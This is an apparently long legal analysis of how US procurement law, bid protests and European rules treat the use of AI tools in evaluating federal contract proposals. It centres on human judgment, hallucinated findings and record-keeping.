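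Tillipman argues that the Administrative Procedure Act, the law behind this standard, presupposes a human who deliberates and understands the basis for the decision. That fairly describes what Congress had in mind in 1946, when there was no alternative, but the test concerns the reasons for a decision. In the test range example, the better plan costs another $30 million. Suppose an AI writes in a draft that this plan would prevent ten days of downtime a year, each costing the Army $1 million, and so save $50 million over a five-year contract. If the evidence supports those figures, the connection between facts and choice is rational, whether a person or an AI did the arithmetic.

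An AI system that reported only a score for each plan would fail under *State Farm*, which rules out an unexplained result whether it comes from a machine or a person. The requirement for human judgment therefore has to come from FAR 15.308.

### Tillipman's argument

Tillipman worries about cases where the file appears to contain the reasons for a decision but nobody in the agency can defend them. In such a case, an understaffed SSA might use an AI tool to rate the proposals, draft the narratives and recommend a winner. The SSA finds no apparent errors in the tool's fifty-page report and adopts it as the agency's decision. When a losing company protests, the SSA can recite the ratings but can't show how the tool traded quality against price. The vendor controls the model and its training data, and the license may keep the agency from examining either.

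Tillipman calls this a documentation paradox. The agency's file gets longer and more polished while it records less human judgment. Lawyers may end up reconstructing the explanation during the lawsuit, to defend a result that nobody in the agency ever understood.

A source selection authority can ask human evaluators what an ambiguous sentence means and have them reconsider a rating that doesn't fit the criteria. An agency may lack both the contractual right and the technical skill to question and correct a proprietary AI tool in the same way. Tillipman wants agencies to negotiate for that right but doubts that they have the leverage. A 2025 executive order tells agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, and the General Services Administration has signed cheap, government-wide deals with leading AI companies on standard commercial terms.

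Tillipman would allow AI in source selection under four conditions:

1. The tool gives its rationale in a form people can read.
2. Its output follows the solicitation's evaluation criteria.
3. It links each conclusion to the content of the proposals.
4. Evaluators can question, revise, supplement or reject the output, and do so in a way that goes beyond cosmetic editing.

The SSA would then still have to judge whether a company's technical advantages justify any additional cost.

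Current language models can easily meet the first three conditions. A model can name the evaluation factor, quote the passage on page 240 and explain why it counts as a strength. This explanation may not describe how the model arrived at its rating, but, as Tillipman acknowledges, *State Farm* doesn't require that. A court needs reasons that fit the record, and an evaluator can check a quoted passage without knowing the model's training data. Opacity is therefore a strong objection to a tool that produces only scores, but a much weaker one to a tool that cites its evidence.

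The fourth condition is harder to meet because it depends on the agency's staff. Evaluators need time and expertise, which no license term can supply, to notice when the model's output praises one company's staffing plan even though the other company's proposal matches it. Tillipman describes a procurement workforce that is smaller, more junior and less experienced than in earlier generations, and warns that tired officials may defer to confident output. Even if an agency bought a tool that satisfied every condition, its SSA could still sign the decision after ten minutes.

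### If the SSA can rely on a board, why not on a model?

An agency defending an AI-assisted award has a good reply to Tillipman. It can argue that if the SSA compares the proposals and adopts sound reasons, it shouldn't matter that a model wrote the first draft, because SSAs have always relied on analyses they didn't write. *Peraton* allowed a specialist to do most of the drafting, *ATSC Aviation* excused the SSA from repeating the board's work, and GAO doesn't require the SSA to read every document. FAR 15.308 lets the SSA use reports by "others" without specifying how those others must produce them.

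This reply is convincing about the SSA's own decision. An SSA who reads an AI draft critically, questions the evaluators and explains the choice has done what the cases require. Tillipman agrees that the suggested framework does not significantly change doctrine.

The reply is weaker if the AI has also replaced the evaluation board. The FAR requires the SSA to establish a team with contracting, legal, logistics, technical and other expertise. The cases that let an SSA rely on others involved people who had judged the bids, and GAO's decision in *Peraton* depended partly on the contracting officer's supervision of the specialist. If a model does the board's work and the SSA merely adopts it, nobody in the agency has judged the bids, and those precedents would offer the agency little support.

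So the law probably allows AI to do much of the reading and drafting, provided that qualified evaluators check its findings and the SSA makes the final comparison. The courts haven't confirmed this. David Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors in bid protests, reported in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* that, as of mid-2026, no protest about an agency's use of generative AI in evaluation had reached a ruling on the merits. One company had raised the argument in a protest and then abandoned it.

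### What survives the rewriting of the FAR

The rewritten FAR keeps the source selection rules in Part 15 but renumbers them. According to Edwards's comparison of the old and new contents, the SSA's responsibilities move from 15.303 to 15.201, the evaluation of proposals from 15.305 to 15.202, and the source selection decision from 15.308 to 15.205. Staff at the General Services Administration have followed the new text since November 3, 2025, but the codified regulation still has the old numbers, and lawyers still cite 15.308. Koses's list of significant changes to Part 15, written for those staff, includes none to the section on the source selection decision.

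The independent-judgment rule is nevertheless the least secure of the four, because it doesn't appear to come from a statute. The codified FAR cites acts of Congress for the SSA's duties to apply only the published factors and to choose the best value, but cites none for independent judgment. The FAR Council could therefore drop the rule without asking Congress, and one aim of the overhaul is to remove language that no statute requires. Even if the final Part 15 keeps the rule, officials will be able to reconsider it later, because OMB has announced a process for reviewing FAR rules at least every four years.

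That final version may differ from the text agencies now use. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the formal proposals go further than the earlier deviations in some places. The firm expects a last set of proposed rules in 2026.

The other three rules are more secure because they rest on statutes, which the FAR Council can't amend. *State Farm* is based on the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency head's power to contract is also statutory, although the numbering in Part 1 of the FAR has changed. Koses, for example, cites the authority to depart from the FAR under both the old subpart 1.4 and a new section 1.304. Changes to Part 7, which contains FAR 7.503, would not alter the FAIR Act's definition of inherently governmental work.

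The list of examples in FAR 7.503 is less protected than the definition. Sheppard Mullin's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Tracker Analysis*, a law firm's record of the changes, reports that the overhaul removed a list of emergency purchasing options from Part 18 on the ground that officials could find it in guidance. If the examples of inherently governmental work were also removed, a losing bidder could still cite the general definition, but the specific words about voting on selection boards would no longer have the force of regulation.

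Meanwhile, looser rules on planning a purchase will give officials more discretion. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) concludes that officials will need new decision-support tools and more training to use that discretion "consistently and defensibly". This may well increase demand for AI among the overstretched staff Tillipman worries about.

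### The budget office's test for high-impact AI

OMB's rules on AI are newer and more specific. In 2025 it issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year and decide which are "high-impact". A use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must manage the risks of high-impact uses through measures that include testing, monitoring, operator training and human oversight.

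Timm thinks there is "no doubt" that using generative AI to evaluate bids meets this test. A tool might disqualify a bid, rank the proposals or assign strengths and weaknesses, any of which can determine who gets the contract. This reading is plausible but less certain than Timm suggests, because the definition refers to effects on "rights or safety" and Timm argues from effects on contractors and government spending. A company has a right to a fair competition under the published rules, but not to the contract itself, so whether the test is met depends on how broadly one reads "rights".

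Under the "principal basis" wording, an agency can argue that the tool is only an aid, and so isn't high-impact, if the evaluators and the SSA really do form their own judgments. The agency is then in effect claiming that its people did the judging, and it should be able to show that they did. But if the tool isn't classed as high-impact, the agency is exempt from the monitoring and training that would help it do so.

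Timm reviewed the inventories of AI uses that civilian agencies published in 2026. More than 50 of the uses involved procurement or administrative work and relied on generative AI, AI agents or language processing. The agencies labeled only one of them high-impact, a Department of Veterans Affairs system for deciding claims and financial matters.

The count is good evidence that agencies rarely apply the label, but it doesn't show how many of these tools evaluate bids. Some, such as the Department of Energy's "AI for Vendor Compliance", may do only routine checking. The most troubling entry for source selection is from the Department of Health and Human Services, which listed a tool for "assisting reviews and co-drafting technical evaluation documents" as not high-impact. The SSA's comparison depends on those documents, so that classification is hard to defend without knowing how much of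 the draft the evaluators rewrite.

The Department of Veterans Affairs uses procurement tools that check compliance and help draft and analyze documents. Timm reports that because the department had not classed these tools as high-impact, it had conducted no independent review, had no process for ongoing monitoring and gave operators no training.

In June 2026, the department's inspector general criticized a related decision not to class VA GPT, a chat tool, as high-impact. Officials had equated using it with using a search engine, an analogy the inspector general called flawed. The report was about clinical use, where a wrong answer can injure a patient, so it doesn't establish that the department also mislabeled its procurement tools. But Timm lists VA GPT among the procurement uses, and a single label for a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to suit both uses. In May 2026, the Department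 of Agriculture's inspector general found weak controls over approved AI uses there and warned that poor inventories increased the risk of unauthorized ones.

Both memoranda exempt the Defense Department, which accounts for more than half of federal contract spending and has the best-documented AI tools for source selection. Timm found only a handful of solicitations that warned bidders about AI evaluation, all from defense agencies. Timm concludes that civilian agencies are hiding their use of AI, while the exempt agencies sometimes disclose theirs voluntarily. But some civilian agencies may not be using AI on bids. And M-25-22 is a memorandum about buying AI, so it may not require an agency to announce that it will use AI to evaluate bids for something else.

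### Calls for a rule on AI in bid evaluation

In October 2026, Federal News Network reported that industry and legal experts were urging the FAR Council to set standards for AI in procurement. Unlike the memoranda, a FAR rule would apply to the Defense Department as well as civilian agencies, and companies could enforce it through protests. A protester generally has to show that an agency violated a statute, a regulation or the terms of the solicitation.

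Companies have reason to think the council will listen. According to the government's own account, *How Public Feedback on Model Deviations Informed the Proposed Rules*, the council received almost 1,600 comments on its model deviations, about 80 percent of them from industry. It changed some of the proposals in response.

So far the government has moved faster to regulate its contractors' use of AI than its own. In June 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause that would require contractors to disclose their use of generative AI on contracts. Timm complains that the draft placed no matching duty on the agency. On October 1 the agency issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts that staff could use immediately, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

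A rule for evaluators could start by requiring the agency to announce in the solicitation that it might use AI and to record in the file where it did. A losing company would then no longer have to guess whether AI was used. Tillipman's first three conditions could also easily become requirements for the tool, because an outsider can check whether an output cites the proposals and follows the published factors.

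Regulating the SSA's part in the decision is harder. The council could require the decision document to state who checked which of the tool's main findings against the proposals, and which findings the SSA rejected. Officials could fill this in carelessly or ask a model to do it. But the document would name people whom a superior or a court could question, and an SSA who had spent only ten minutes on the draft would have to make a false statement to hide that.

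## How AI-assisted awards are tested in bid protests

Nobody audits most award decisions to see whether an official exercised judgment. Usually the checking is left to a losing company, which has money at stake and lawyers to read the file. If AI invents a flaw in a proposal and the evaluators don't catch the error, a bid protest is probably the most likely way to expose it. But a protest mainly tests whether the agency's documents support the award and whether an error could have changed the winner, and only indirectly addresses who or what did the evaluating.

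### GAO and the Court of Federal Claims

GAO and the US Court of Federal Claims both review roughly whether the evaluation was reasonable, followed the solicitation and complied with procurement law, without rescoring the proposals. They differ more in procedure than in these standards.

| | GAO | Court of Federal Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to challenge an award | Usually 10 days after the company learns of the problem or has a required debriefing | No short fixed deadline, but delay can count against the company |
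| Time to a decision | 100 days | No limit |
| Pause on the new contract | Automatic if the company files fast enough, unless the agency overrides it | Only if a judge orders it or the government agrees |
| Outcome | A recommendation | A binding order |
| Orders under existing defense contracts | Only those above $35 million | Generally none |

A dispute over military satellite terminals shows how much these differences can matter. The solicitation required terminals to have a particular certification by the time companies submitted their proposals. The Air Force chose iGov's $180 million offer over ATP Gov's $300 million one, although iGov's terminal did not yet have the certification. GAO sustained, or upheld, ATP's protest. But ATP had not protested within five days of its debriefing, the deadline for automatically pausing the contract, so iGov had kept working on it. The Air Force then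 refused to redo the competition, citing cost, delay and national security. ATP couldn't go to court either, because the purchase was an order under an existing contract. In its annual report to Congress, GAO (2025) concluded that ATP had no effective relief and recommended a private bill to repay what the company had spent on its proposal.

Such refusals are rare. GAO reported one in fiscal year 2025 and none in fiscal 2026. It also reported meeting its 100-day limit in every 2026 case, after extending deadlines because of a 43-day government shutdown.

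A company that objects to the terms of a competition normally has to protest before proposals are due. U.S. Special Operations Command announced in advance that it might use AI, so a bidder who thought this unlawful in principle would probably have had to protest before that deadline. After the award, the bidder could still protest any errors the tool made.

In both forums the company must also show competitive prejudice. At GAO, this means a reasonable possibility that the company would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. The court uses similar language. In October 2026 it ordered the Air Force to redo a price analysis for construction services because the protester had "a greater than an insubstantial chance" of becoming an awardee, according to Law360's *Air Force Must Redo Price Analysis In Construction Contract*. Law360's *Feds Ordered To Revisit Lock-And-Dam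 Contract Award* describes another case, in which a judge scrapped an award for a project in Oklahoma because uneven evaluation may have decided who won.

Some companies never get a court to review the award. Bloomberg Government's *Army Intelligence Contract Protest Rejected for a Lack of Harm* (2026) reports that a court found United Defense lacked standing to challenge an Army intelligence contract worth about $100 million because the Army had already rejected its proposal as technically unacceptable. A company that software wrongly screens out would presumably have to overturn that rejection before a judge would hear its complaints about the winner.

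### How often protests succeed

GAO received 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025, 6 percent fewer than the year before, while protests at the court increased, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*. GAO decided 380 protests on the merits and sustained 53 of them, or 14 percent. The most common reason was an unreasonable technical evaluation. In GAO's example, an agency credited the winner with staffing an 11-month period when the company had offered staff for only nine months, an error people would call a hallucination if a language model had made it.

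GAO's "effectiveness rate", the share of all closed protests in which the company obtained some relief, is much higher, at 52 percent. It counts protests that GAO sustained and those in which the agency voluntarily took corrective action, such as agreeing to reevaluate proposals. GAO closed 1,676 protests that year, so about 870 brought some relief. In roughly 800 of those, the agency took corrective action without a ruling against it.

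A protester that gets relief doesn't necessarily win the contract. In June 2025 Salient CRGT protested a Defense Department award for cloud services, and the agency agreed to reevaluate but then chose the same winner. GAO also counts docket numbers instead of competitions, so one company's challenge to one award can count several times.

In Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), three lawyers from Covington & Burling argue that these figures reveal no wave of frivolous protests. Congress nevertheless included a "loser pays" provision in the 2026 defense authorization act that financially penalizes unsuccessful GAO protesters in certain circumstances. Companies often have only a suspicion that AI was used, and the provision may discourage them from alleging it on that basis.

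The statistics can't show how often AI causes errors, because agencies don't report why they take corrective action. If a protest reveals that an agency's AI tool listed a weakness that wasn't in the proposal, the agency can reevaluate the proposals without mentioning the tool. The clearest AI mistakes may therefore never reach a published decision.

### The White Sands award

White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico is the Defense Department's largest open-air land test range. In May 2025 the Army asked companies to bid for engineering support there, in a best-value tradeoff in which the other factors together mattered significantly more than price. Three companies submitted proposals. The protest was about two of them, TRAX International and Southwest Range Services, which held the existing contract. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), a decision of May 14, records how the Army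 rated them:

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mission capability overall | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
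| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Evaluated price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The source selection authority (SSA) saw no meaningful difference in past performance or small business participation. The SSA considered Southwest Range's proposal superior in mission capability, the most important factor, despite the equal ratings, and decided that this superiority was worth about $29.4 million.

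The evaluators assigned TRAX one weakness, which concerned its plan for taking over the existing workforce. They wrote that TRAX would do this by mirroring the range's organizational structure. TRAX protested that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and that the relevant section described no such plan. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness.

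GAO found the mistake harmless. The SSA had listed the weakness among the evaluators' findings but did not mention it when explaining why Southwest Range's proposal was better. That explanation relied on the winner's strengths. The weakness also fell under continuity of operations, which counted for significantly less than management and staffing.

The count of strengths supports GAO's conclusion. Even without TRAX's weakness, Southwest Range would have had five significant strengths to TRAX's one, and each would have had four other strengths. But GAO did not discuss whether the weakness had lowered TRAX's rating for continuity of operations from outstanding to good. A lower rating could have influenced the SSA even if the written reasons did not mention it.

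TRAX had benefited from the same rule a few months earlier. The Army had awarded it a $780 million contract to support three test centers, and Southwest Range, which had offered $725 million, protested. GAO found a "clear error" in the evaluation of past performance but no competitive prejudice, so TRAX kept the contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026).

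### TRAX's claim that AI invented the weakness

In late July 2026, TRAX sued in the Court of Federal Claims, asking for a new evaluation and a new decision. In its complaint, TRAX calls the weakness "a classic AI hallucination" and alleges that nobody on the evaluation board checked it before sending the board's report to the SSA.

The Army has admitted that the weakness was a mistake but not that AI caused it, and GAO's decision doesn't mention AI. TRAX infers that the board used AI from the kind of mistake and from the Army's alleged refusal to say whether it did.

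The mistake is weak evidence of AI use. By TRAX's own account, the word "mirroring" appeared in another section of its proposal, and either a language model or a tired evaluator might well attribute a phrase to the wrong section. The Army's alleged silence is stronger evidence, although an agency that expects a lawsuit has other reasons to say little.

TRAX's better argument is that the source selection authority (SSA) simply adopted the board's findings, even if the SSA did not use AI, as the Army says. If an AI tool wrote the false weakness, it may also have written the strengths that won Southwest Range the contract.

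GAO had already compared some of those strengths with the proposals, and they were accurate, whether a person or a machine wrote them. TRAX had argued, for example, that Southwest Range promised to keep only 97 percent of the existing workforce, although the evaluators had credited it with 100 percent. GAO found that the proposal did promise to retain everyone. TRAX had misread the 97 percent figure, which described what Southwest Range had achieved at the start of its 2019 contract. The evaluators had also praised Southwest Range's streamlined management, and the organizational charts supported them. Several of TRAX's departments reported through a deputy manager, while Southwest Range's reported directly to the program manager.

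GAO and the court largely leave it to the agency to decide whether a promise to keep the workforce is a "significant strength" or just a "strength", a question that accuracy doesn't settle. In the complaint, quoted in Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, TRAX argues that the court respects agencies' judgments and discretion, "not algorithms". This is its strongest argument, since a board that merely copied a tool's labels would have exercised no expert judgment, but TRAX would have to prove that the board did so.

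TRAX also argues that removing the weakness could have changed the award, given the $29.4 million price difference. GAO's decision does not bind the court, so a judge may disagree with it. But the judge will read the same SSA decision document that GAO read, and the SSA's reasons in it don't depend on the weakness.

The Army has declined to comment on the lawsuit, which was pending when Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* reported on it in August 2026. The court does not appear to have published a ruling since.

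### An unsupported finding that did matter

In January 2026 GAO ruled on a similar mistake by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and reached the opposite result. DIA had chosen General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) for a task order of about $815 million to provide intelligence analysis for US Central Command. The companies presented their technical proposals orally, and DIA recorded the presentations. The order was to go to the company with the highest-rated presentation if its price was fair and reasonable.

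SOS International (SOSi) received the same overall rating as GDIT and offered a slightly lower price. The evaluators made four findings in SOSi's favor and one against it, while GDIT had three in its favor and none against. The finding against SOSi was that it had answered a question about video systems by citing its experience with CENTRIXS, a military network that Central Command no longer used.

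In *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026), GAO's lawyers checked the recording and found that the answer lasted less than five minutes and did not mention CENTRIXS. SOSi had mentioned the network once, in answer to a different question. DIA submitted a declaration in which the chair of the evaluation team repeated the finding but pointed to nothing in the recording that supported it.

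Another losing bidder, Amentum, made a similar complaint. The evaluators had faulted its training plan for not mentioning any intention to "upskill" the current workforce. On the recording, Amentum used that word within the first five minutes. GAO sustained both protests and recommended that DIA reevaluate the proposals and make a new decision.

Nothing in GAO's decision suggests that AI was involved, and the evaluators had "debated" which version of the network SOSi meant. Yet their mistake closely resembles the one at White Sands. In both cases, the evaluators attributed a phrase from one part of a proposal to another part and counted it against the company. People evidently make this kind of mistake too, so TRAX can't establish that AI was responsible from the type of mistake alone.

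The two protests ended differently because of what each SSA wrote. DIA's SSA relied on the false finding, writing that GDIT's presentation had no notable drawbacks while SOSi had talked about an obsolete system. GAO could not tell who would have won a proper comparison, and it resolves such doubt in the protester's favor. The SSA at White Sands did not cite the false weakness as a reason for the award.

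This gives agencies an incentive to base a decision on a few well-supported strengths rather than candidly discuss every finding. Such a decision is easier to defend because each additional reason may turn out to be false.

### Does it matter who made the mistake?

The law seems to treat a single factual finding the same way whether a person or software made it. An agency that can't point to support for the finding in the record risks losing the protest. SOSi did not have to explain why the evaluators thought it had mentioned CENTRIXS. If a transcription tool had moved the word into the wrong answer, GAO would presumably have ruled the same way. This makes sense because the company suffers the same harm either way.

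The origin of a mistake matters mainly because it affects how far the rest of the file can be trusted. An evaluator's misreading of one passage tells us little about how carefully a colleague read another. But if a tool invented a weakness, its other findings are suspect too, because it may have processed every proposal. The usual test for prejudice doesn't account for this. At White Sands, GAO set aside the one false weakness and asked whether the rest of the SSA's reasoning still held. That approach is sound when mistakes are isolated. If a tool had drafted the whole report, someone should check a good sample of its other findings before calling the error harmless.

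People and machines differ only in degree here, because a board can also repeat a mistake, for instance if its chair misunderstands one of the criteria. In the DIA case, GAO found support for Amentum's claim that the evaluators had held it to a stricter standard than GDIT. Errors by human evaluators can therefore also be a reason to examine the rest of the file more closely.

Both forums are much stricter about AI mistakes in filings by companies and their lawyers. *You Can't Spell Sanction without "A" and "I"*, an article by the law firm Smith Anderson, reports that GAO considers invented legal citations a rapidly escalating problem and intends to use its power to impose sanctions. In *Sanders v. United States* (2025), the Court of Federal Claims called such citations an "abuse of the adversary system". A lawyer who cites an invented case may face sanctions even if the client would have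 lost anyway, whereas an agency whose evaluators record an invented weakness loses the protest only if the weakness might have changed the award.

The difference exists because lawyers owe honesty to the court, while a protest is meant to correct an award that may have gone to the wrong company. But it gives an agency less reason to check its evaluators' AI drafts than a law firm has to check its own.

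### Proving that an agency used AI

A company can overturn a false finding without proving that AI was involved, but it needs that proof if it complains that software made the judgment, for example in breach of the independent-judgment rule. So far, companies have had little success.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency wanted a contractor to provide cloud services supporting the IT system that the government uses for background checks. It chose a company that had quoted $472 million over Salient CRGT, which had quoted $550 million. In its second protest over the award, Salient alleged that the agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The agency replied that "human evaluators" had assessed the quotations. Salient did not respond to this in its comments, so GAO dismissed the allegation as abandoned in a footnote to its decision, *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026).

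The agency's answer did not rule out AI use, because evaluators who paste a chatbot's text into their report are still human evaluators. Salient could have asked whether they used AI, for which tasks, and what it produced. The reason Salient dropped the point is unknown, but a company normally has only ten days to comment on the agency's report, and it has little to say without evidence.

Even if Salient had succeeded on this point, it might not have won the contract. It had received the lowest possible rating on two of the technical factors. GAO reasoned that even if the agency raised both to the highest rating, Salient would only equal the winner on quality while charging about $78 million more. The purchase was also an order from a government-wide schedule of pre-approved contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires only limited documentation for such orders, which makes it harder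 to discover how an agency used AI.

Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that agencies "have to prove a human meaningfully reviewed" whatever AI produced. Salient's case suggests that this is too optimistic, since the agency there didn't have to prove any such review and one unchallenged statement was enough. David Timm, the protest lawyer who reviewed agencies' AI inventories, expects more protests over AI errors but told Washington Technology that they will be harder to prove if agencies don't follow the budget office's rules on AI.

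Rushing hopes that TRAX can use its lawsuit to make the government hand over information about AI. This is possible but difficult, because the court normally decides protests on the administrative record, the documents on which the agency based its decision. Judge Tapp did so in a dispute over an Air Force navigation system. Judges usually allow additions only if they can't review the award properly without them. TRAX would have to argue that the court can't decide whether to defer to the board without knowing whether the board or a tool wrote the findings. The government would probably answer that the board adopted the final report, so earlier drafts are irrelevant. A company is also unlikely to get to question the evaluators at GAO, which held hearings in only three cases in fiscal 2025.

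Sometimes the evidence may no longer exist. In the notice about its possible use of AI, Special Operations Command also told bidders that it does not save the tool's output. The command promises that its people will make all the final judgments, and the output would be some of the best evidence of whether they do. Without it, nobody can compare what the tool wrote with what the evaluators signed. The command may have security reasons for not leaving extracts from companies' proposals in another system, and it could argue that discarding the output is no different from evaluators throwing away rough notes.

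Unauthorized use is even harder to prove. If an evaluator secretly puts a proposal into a public chatbot, the agency's lawyers may assure GAO in good faith that people did the evaluation. The company can't request the chatbot record because the agency doesn't know it exists.

### What records would settle these disputes

GAO could resolve SOSi's complaint because DIA had recorded the presentations. For AI, notes on who checked each finding, and against which passage, would be a start, but an agency would also need to keep:

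- the name and version of each tool, who used it, and for what;
- the instructions and documents the evaluators gave it;
- its output before anyone edited it;
- successive drafts of the board's report, showing who changed what.

At White Sands, a reliable record of the board's tools could immediately settle whether it used AI. If it didn't, TRAX's theory is wrong. If it did, the unedited output would show whether the tool produced the mirroring weakness or an evaluator added it later, and the drafts would show whether anyone questioned the tool's ratings.

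A judge would need to read even these records carefully. If the evaluators rejected some of the tool's findings and rewrote others, they clearly exercised some judgment. If they changed nothing, they may have copied the output blindly or checked it and agreed, and only the notes on who checked each finding would help a judge tell which. An expert could also rerun the tool with the same instructions to see whether it repeats a mistake. But language models can give different answers to the same request, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version the agency used.

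Confidentiality is not a good reason to discard these records, because lawyers in GAO protests already read competitors' proposals and internal evaluations under protective orders. Such orders covered the TRAX, Amentum and Salient cases. Storage should also cost very little compared with a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The bigger obstacle is that keeping good records can make an agency more likely to lose a protest. Without its recordings, DIA could have relied on its evaluators' memory of the presentation to dispute SOSi's. Saving AI output likewise gives losing companies more to attack, so agencies have little reason to do it voluntarily. GAO or the court could change this by refusing to defer to an evaluation when the agency used AI and kept no evidence that its people checked the results. In DIA's case, GAO applied the principle that an agency bears the risk of losing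 if it has no documents to support the content of a finding. The change would extend that principle to the judgment behind the finding.

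## What European and other legal systems require

In the United States, a company that thinks software chose the winner has to base its argument on rules that officials wrote for human decision-makers. Italy's public contracts code specifically covers automation. It requires agencies to automate their purchasing where they can, but also to involve a person who can overrule the result. Few other legal systems have such a direct rule on whether a machine alone may decide an award.

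| System | May a machine alone decide an award? | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | No, a person must be able to refute the result | Public contracts code, Article 30 |
| European Union | No general answer, but a formula may rank bids in an electronic auction | Procurement directives |
| United Kingdom | No express answer, but the buyer must explain the scores | Procurement Act 2023 |
| Canada | Not if the impact is high, assuming the rule covers awards | Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
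| Australia | Probably not, unless a statute allows it | *Pintarich* judgment |
| Albania | The government promised to move that way | Political announcement |

### Italy's right to refute the machine

Article 30 of Italy's 2023 public procurement code directs public buyers to automate their work "where possible" and lists AI as one way to do so. A companion provision, quoted in Benelli's digest of Italian law on AI, *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (2025), applies this to the evaluation of bids, depending on the type of procedure. AlgorithmWatch argues in *Italy Introduces Entirely Automated Public Tenders* that the code makes complete automation possible, from defining the need to selecting the winner.

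Article 30 attaches three conditions to automated decisions, though:

1. A company has the right to know that the agency used automation in a decision about it, and to receive meaningful information about the logic.
2. The process must include human input capable of "checking, validating, or disproving" the decision, in the translation by the law firm Portolano Cavallo (2024).
3. The agency must take measures to prevent discriminatory effects on companies.

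This guarantees the power to reject, one of the four things that human judgment can mean, but it doesn't require anyone to weigh the bids independently. How much it requires depends on what "capable" means. If the word refers only to legal power, an official who validates an AI's ranking after ten minutes has complied. If it refers to practical ability, the official also needs enough time and information to find a mistake. The practical reading seems better, because an official can't check a ranking without being able to tell whether it is wrong.

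The conditions come from lawsuits by Italian schoolteachers. In 2015 Italy hired teachers on a large scale, and the education ministry used an algorithm to match them with posts. Some teachers were assigned to distant provinces while colleagues ranked below them got the places they had wanted. The displaced teachers sued, and the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on the algorithm twice in 2019.

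In judgment 2270 in April, the court approved of automating large numbers of standard decisions, but held that the ministry had to disclose how the algorithm worked so that judges could review it. It also held that officials had to settle any discretionary choices when they designed the software. In judgment 8472 in December, the court saw no reason in principle to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions. It drew on EU data-protection law to set out the three conditions that Article 30 now repeats, and used the English phrase "human in the loop" for the human input it required.

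The change between the two judgments matters a great deal for a best-value tradeoff. Under the April approach, an agency could let software apply weights of 40 and 60 to the evaluators' marks, but could not let it decide whether a better plan for the test range was worth another $30 million. Germany's administrative procedure law still has a similar limit, allowing fully automated decisions only where a statute permits them and the official has no discretion. Italy's procurement code has no such limit, so an AI may apparently propose the whole tradeoff as long as a person can refute it.

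We have little evidence yet of how Article 30 works in practice. When AlgorithmWatch wrote about the code, nobody had implemented a fully automated tender, and the Italian rulings since then mostly concern related questions. Genuessi (2025), in *L'impiego dell'intelligenza artificiale nel giudizio di anomalia dell'offerta*, discusses a March 2025 judgment by the regional administrative court in Lazio, but that dispute was about a company that included AI in its own technical offer. A 2025 Council of State judgment that Benelli quotes lets agencies choose how they acquire software and mentions a power to withhold source code from outsiders to protect trade secrets.

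That power is hard to reconcile with Article 30, which requires agencies to obtain the source code and documentation of the tools they buy. The dispute may not matter much for a language model, because its source code would reveal almost nothing about why it rated one staffing plan above another.

Italy's general AI law, adopted in September 2025, lets public bodies use AI to support their decisions but keeps a person solely responsible for the result. Galetta and d'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, connect this rule with an older approach in Italian law, in which technology supports decisions that remain the responsibility of human officials. Piantedosi (2025) discusses the same idea in procurement as a "reserve of humanity", and Osborne Clarke's *Regulated public procurement* describes a similar notion taking hold in Spain. But making an official responsible for an award doesn't ensure that the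 official has judged the bids, which is also a limit of the argument from accountability.

### What EU law adds

The main EU procurement directive, from 2014, doesn't explicitly require a person to evaluate bids. Its rules on electronic auctions come closest to addressing the question. After a full first evaluation, companies submit improved prices or other measurable terms online, and the bids are automatically ranked again using a formula that the buyer disclosed in the invitation. The buyer must then award the contract according to the result. The directive excludes some contracts for intellectual work, such as building design, from these auctions on the ground that automatic methods can't rank them.

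A machine may determine the winner only where a published formula can measure the difference between bids. This limit is still law, although the stated reason for it is out of date, since a language model will readily rank architectural designs. A better reason today would be that nobody can check such a ranking against a formula.

Even outside auctions, European awards leave less to a final decision-maker than American ones do. Buyers normally publish numerical weights for price and quality, so once evaluators have marked the bids, a calculation determines the winner. There may be no later step in which an official like the American source selection authority decides whether a better bid is worth a higher price, so evaluators and buyers exercise nearly all their judgment in setting the weights and assigning the marks.

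Under EU law, a losing company can ask why it lost and what advantages the winning bid had over its own, and the buyer must answer within 15 days. A separate directive on remedies requires the buyer to wait before signing the contract, usually for at least ten days after notifying the bidders. During that time, a losing company can ask a court or review body to suspend the process or annul the award. Like the *State Farm* standard, these rules allow the buyer's reasons to be tested regardless of who wrote them.

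In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), a Belgian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a buyer doesn't have to publish its detailed evaluation method, but in principle must fix that method before it opens the bids. The case didn't involve AI, but a buyer who rewrites a model's instructions after seeing its first ranking might well break this rule. The buyer would also find it hard to rebut a charge of favoritism without records of the original instructions.

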